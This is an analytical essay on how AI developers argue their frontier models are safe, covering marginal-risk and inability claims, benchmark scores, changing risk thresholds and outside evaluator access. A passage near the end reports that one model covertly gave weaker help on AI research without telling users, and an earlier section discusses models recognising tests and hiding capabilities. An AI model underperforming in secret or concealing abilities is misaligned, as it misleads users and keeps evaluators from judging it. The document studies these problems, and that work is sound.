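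A marginal-risk claim, meaning a claim that a model adds little risk beyond that of existing models, also doesn't show that the existing models are safe. If Kimi K3 can already help novices cause serious harm, Beam could be just as dangerous and still receive a Limited rating. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework also uses marginal risk, which makes its assessment depend partly on what other companies have done. Each company can then cite the others to justify its own decisions, and risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. A baseline with a fixed date would reveal the increase.

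### Meta's Code World Model

Meta made a marginal-risk claim from the start for Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight programming model. Its May 2026 report concludes that the model adds no frontier risks beyond those in the current AI ecosystem, based on a comparison with three open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b).

Code World Model scored 31.2% on the human-pathogen test and 23.8% on virology, against expert references of 31% and 22%. These scores would make an absolute inability claim hard to defend, because the model did about as well as the experts. The relative claim is better supported, since gpt-oss-120b scored higher on both tests, at 48.1% and 40.7%.

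Meta slightly overstates the case when it describes Code World Model as consistently at or below the level of the other models. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, for example, Code World Model scored 17.7%, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick (15.9%) and Qwen3-Coder (12.5%) but behind gpt-oss-120b (25.0%). However, an attacker can choose the best model for each job, so Code World Model should be compared with the highest score among the other models, which it did not beat in any of the published tables.

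The weakest premise is that elicitation was adequate. Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't retrain the model to remove refusals or add harmful skills. This assumption doesn't suit an open model, because one expert can publish a retrained version for others to use. For the hacking tests, Meta gave the models only a command line and Python, with 15 minutes per attempt. Meta acknowledges that richer tools might reveal more ability, that the tests leave out areas such as cloud systems, and that none reproduced a full corporate network.

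Most of these limits applied to all four models, so they weaken the comparison less than they would a claim of absolute inability. Retraining is the exception, because a model built for programming might gain more from hacking practice than the others would, and Meta didn't test this. OpenAI's worst-case test offers some reassurance, since extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but gpt-oss is a different model.

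Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b, the baseline model, sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, which may have lowered its score. A baseline score that is too low makes the new model look more dangerous by comparison, so this flaw would bias the comparison toward caution.

Meta's claim is better supported than Reflection AI's conclusion about novices, mainly because it is more modest. But the two reports together show how far the baseline can move. The best open model scored 48.1% on the human-pathogen test in Meta's report and 61% in Reflection AI's, although the question sets may differ. Beam is now part of the baseline for the next open model's marginal-risk claim.

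### Where the leading companies still claim inability

The leading companies have given up some inability claims and kept others:

| Company and model | Ability | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | The model has it |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Falls short, "with some uncertainty" |
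| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automating AI research | Well below the company's researchers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks at the Critical level | The model has it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks at the critical level | Not reached, but past the alert threshold |

Anthropic's claim about novel weapons has become harder to interpret because the threshold has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. The model would probably have crossed the threshold Anthropic used until May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. Readers therefore can't assume that "below the threshold" refers to the same level of ability in two successive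 reports.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's newest model underlies both products. Strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards let Anthropic offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

OpenAI gave up its inability claim for Critical cyberattacks in August, partly because of expert assessments. It still went on to release GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described in the system card as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The argument for releasing the model therefore can't be that it is unable to carry out such attacks.

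Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company's framework covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind also uses an alert threshold below the critical level. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

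Some inability claims are part of broader arguments. Anthropic breaks its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings into eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale. Any of these could undermine a claim based on models failing tests, though the wider argument also relies on monitoring and evidence about the models' behaviour.

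### Expert judgement in place of tests

When a model scores too high on a test for the result to show inability, companies often compare the model with people instead. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. These judgements can cover things that tests miss, such as whether a model notices that a month-long project is heading in the wrong direction.

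Experts' predictions in this field have a mixed record, however. Forecasters expected AI to help more of Active Site's novices succeed than it did, but a model solved the Zero Energy network sooner than the head of AISI expected. Underestimating a model, as in the second case, is the dangerous mistake for an inability claim.

A staff survey has the same weakness. Suppose a company asks 16 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 16 say no. If they were a random sample, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 17% of its researchers think the model could. But this only limits how many researchers hold that opinion, and even surveying a thousand of them wouldn't show whether it was right. Colleagues also share tools and habits, and often a financial interest in the release, so they may all miss the same thing. The company could learn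 more by asking them to predict whether the model will finish a particular project within a week, and then having the model try.

Whether a model can replace a researcher may also be the wrong question. If AI did half of every researcher's work almost instantly, a team could produce twice as much even if the model could not replace any of them. Anthropic therefore has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it said Opus 5 did not cross. Acceleration is also hard to measure. METR's estimates for the company varied so much that, for any threshold within their range, it would be doubtful whether the threshold had been crossed.

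Expert judgement is more reliable as a reason for caution than as a reason for confidence. Experts can show that a route to harm exists by finding one that works, but they can also miss routes. OpenAI used expert assessments as a reason for caution in August. Anthropic was similarly cautious about Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to make weapons. It still treated the model as having the ability.

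### Whether inability arguments remain usable

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that some researchers expected inability arguments to stop working soon. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already close to experts on some tests. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview fixed 75% of the errors in a set of laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access fixed about 79%.

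Shlegeris's prediction was right about known biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the relevant ability, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent that July. The prediction was somewhat early for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's High rating came in April 2026 and its Critical rating in September. For novel weapons and automated AI research, it had not come true by September 2026, when Anthropic still claimed inability in both areas. But Anthropic had changed both thresholds by then and expressed some doubt about the claim on novel weapons, so these claims are only modest evidence against the prediction.

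His prediction is compatible with the AI Security Institute's view that confidence should fall gradually as scores near a threshold. The example of M shows why that view makes sense. Suppose M's threshold is 9 challenges, and the combined error in the tests and the threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 challenges. If M solves 1 challenge, the chance that its true ability is above the threshold is about 0.4%. If it solves 6, which is still below the threshold, the chance is about 16%.

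Developers have a harder time arguing that an AI is safe once inability arguments fail. Transformer quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, who said that they would then have to argue that the AI can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for that. A developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to stretch an inability claim or replace it with a marginal-risk claim, because the alternatives are more work.

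### What outsiders need to see

Reporting standards tell developers what to publish about a test. *Evaluation Cards* proposes a shared record that links each score to the benchmark, the model and the settings of the run. Its analysis of 101,843 published results found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompt or sampling setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

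STREAM is a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. *Evaluation Cards* classifies it as a partial reporting framework that doesn't cover data from individual runs.

Good reporting makes a study's faults easier to find but doesn't remove them. Reflection AI published enough detail for readers to see that its trial had no comparison group without AI. For an inability claim, the most useful details would be refusal counts, full transcripts, results at several budgets, and a statement, made before the test, of what result would change the developer's mind.

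Outsiders can check more if they can test the model themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
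| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including retraining | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

A release based on an inability argument depends on test results by definition, so AL3 seems the right level for it. Only AL3 lets outsiders check whether a model that failed a test would pass after retraining. Outsiders also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hardly enough to find and fix broken tasks, let alone run a trial with people.

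Testing the public version of a model is a poor way to establish inability. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 at launch deliberately gave weaker help with building highly capable AI, without telling the user. Until Anthropic modified this behavior, an outsider testing the public model's ability to do AI research could have recorded a failure that didn't reflect its ability, with no way of knowing.

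Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of this with secure connections, legal agreements and restricted accounts. The worry about leaks is weakest for a model like Beam, because the company is about to publish the weights anyway. Outside testing before release is also most valuable for such a model.
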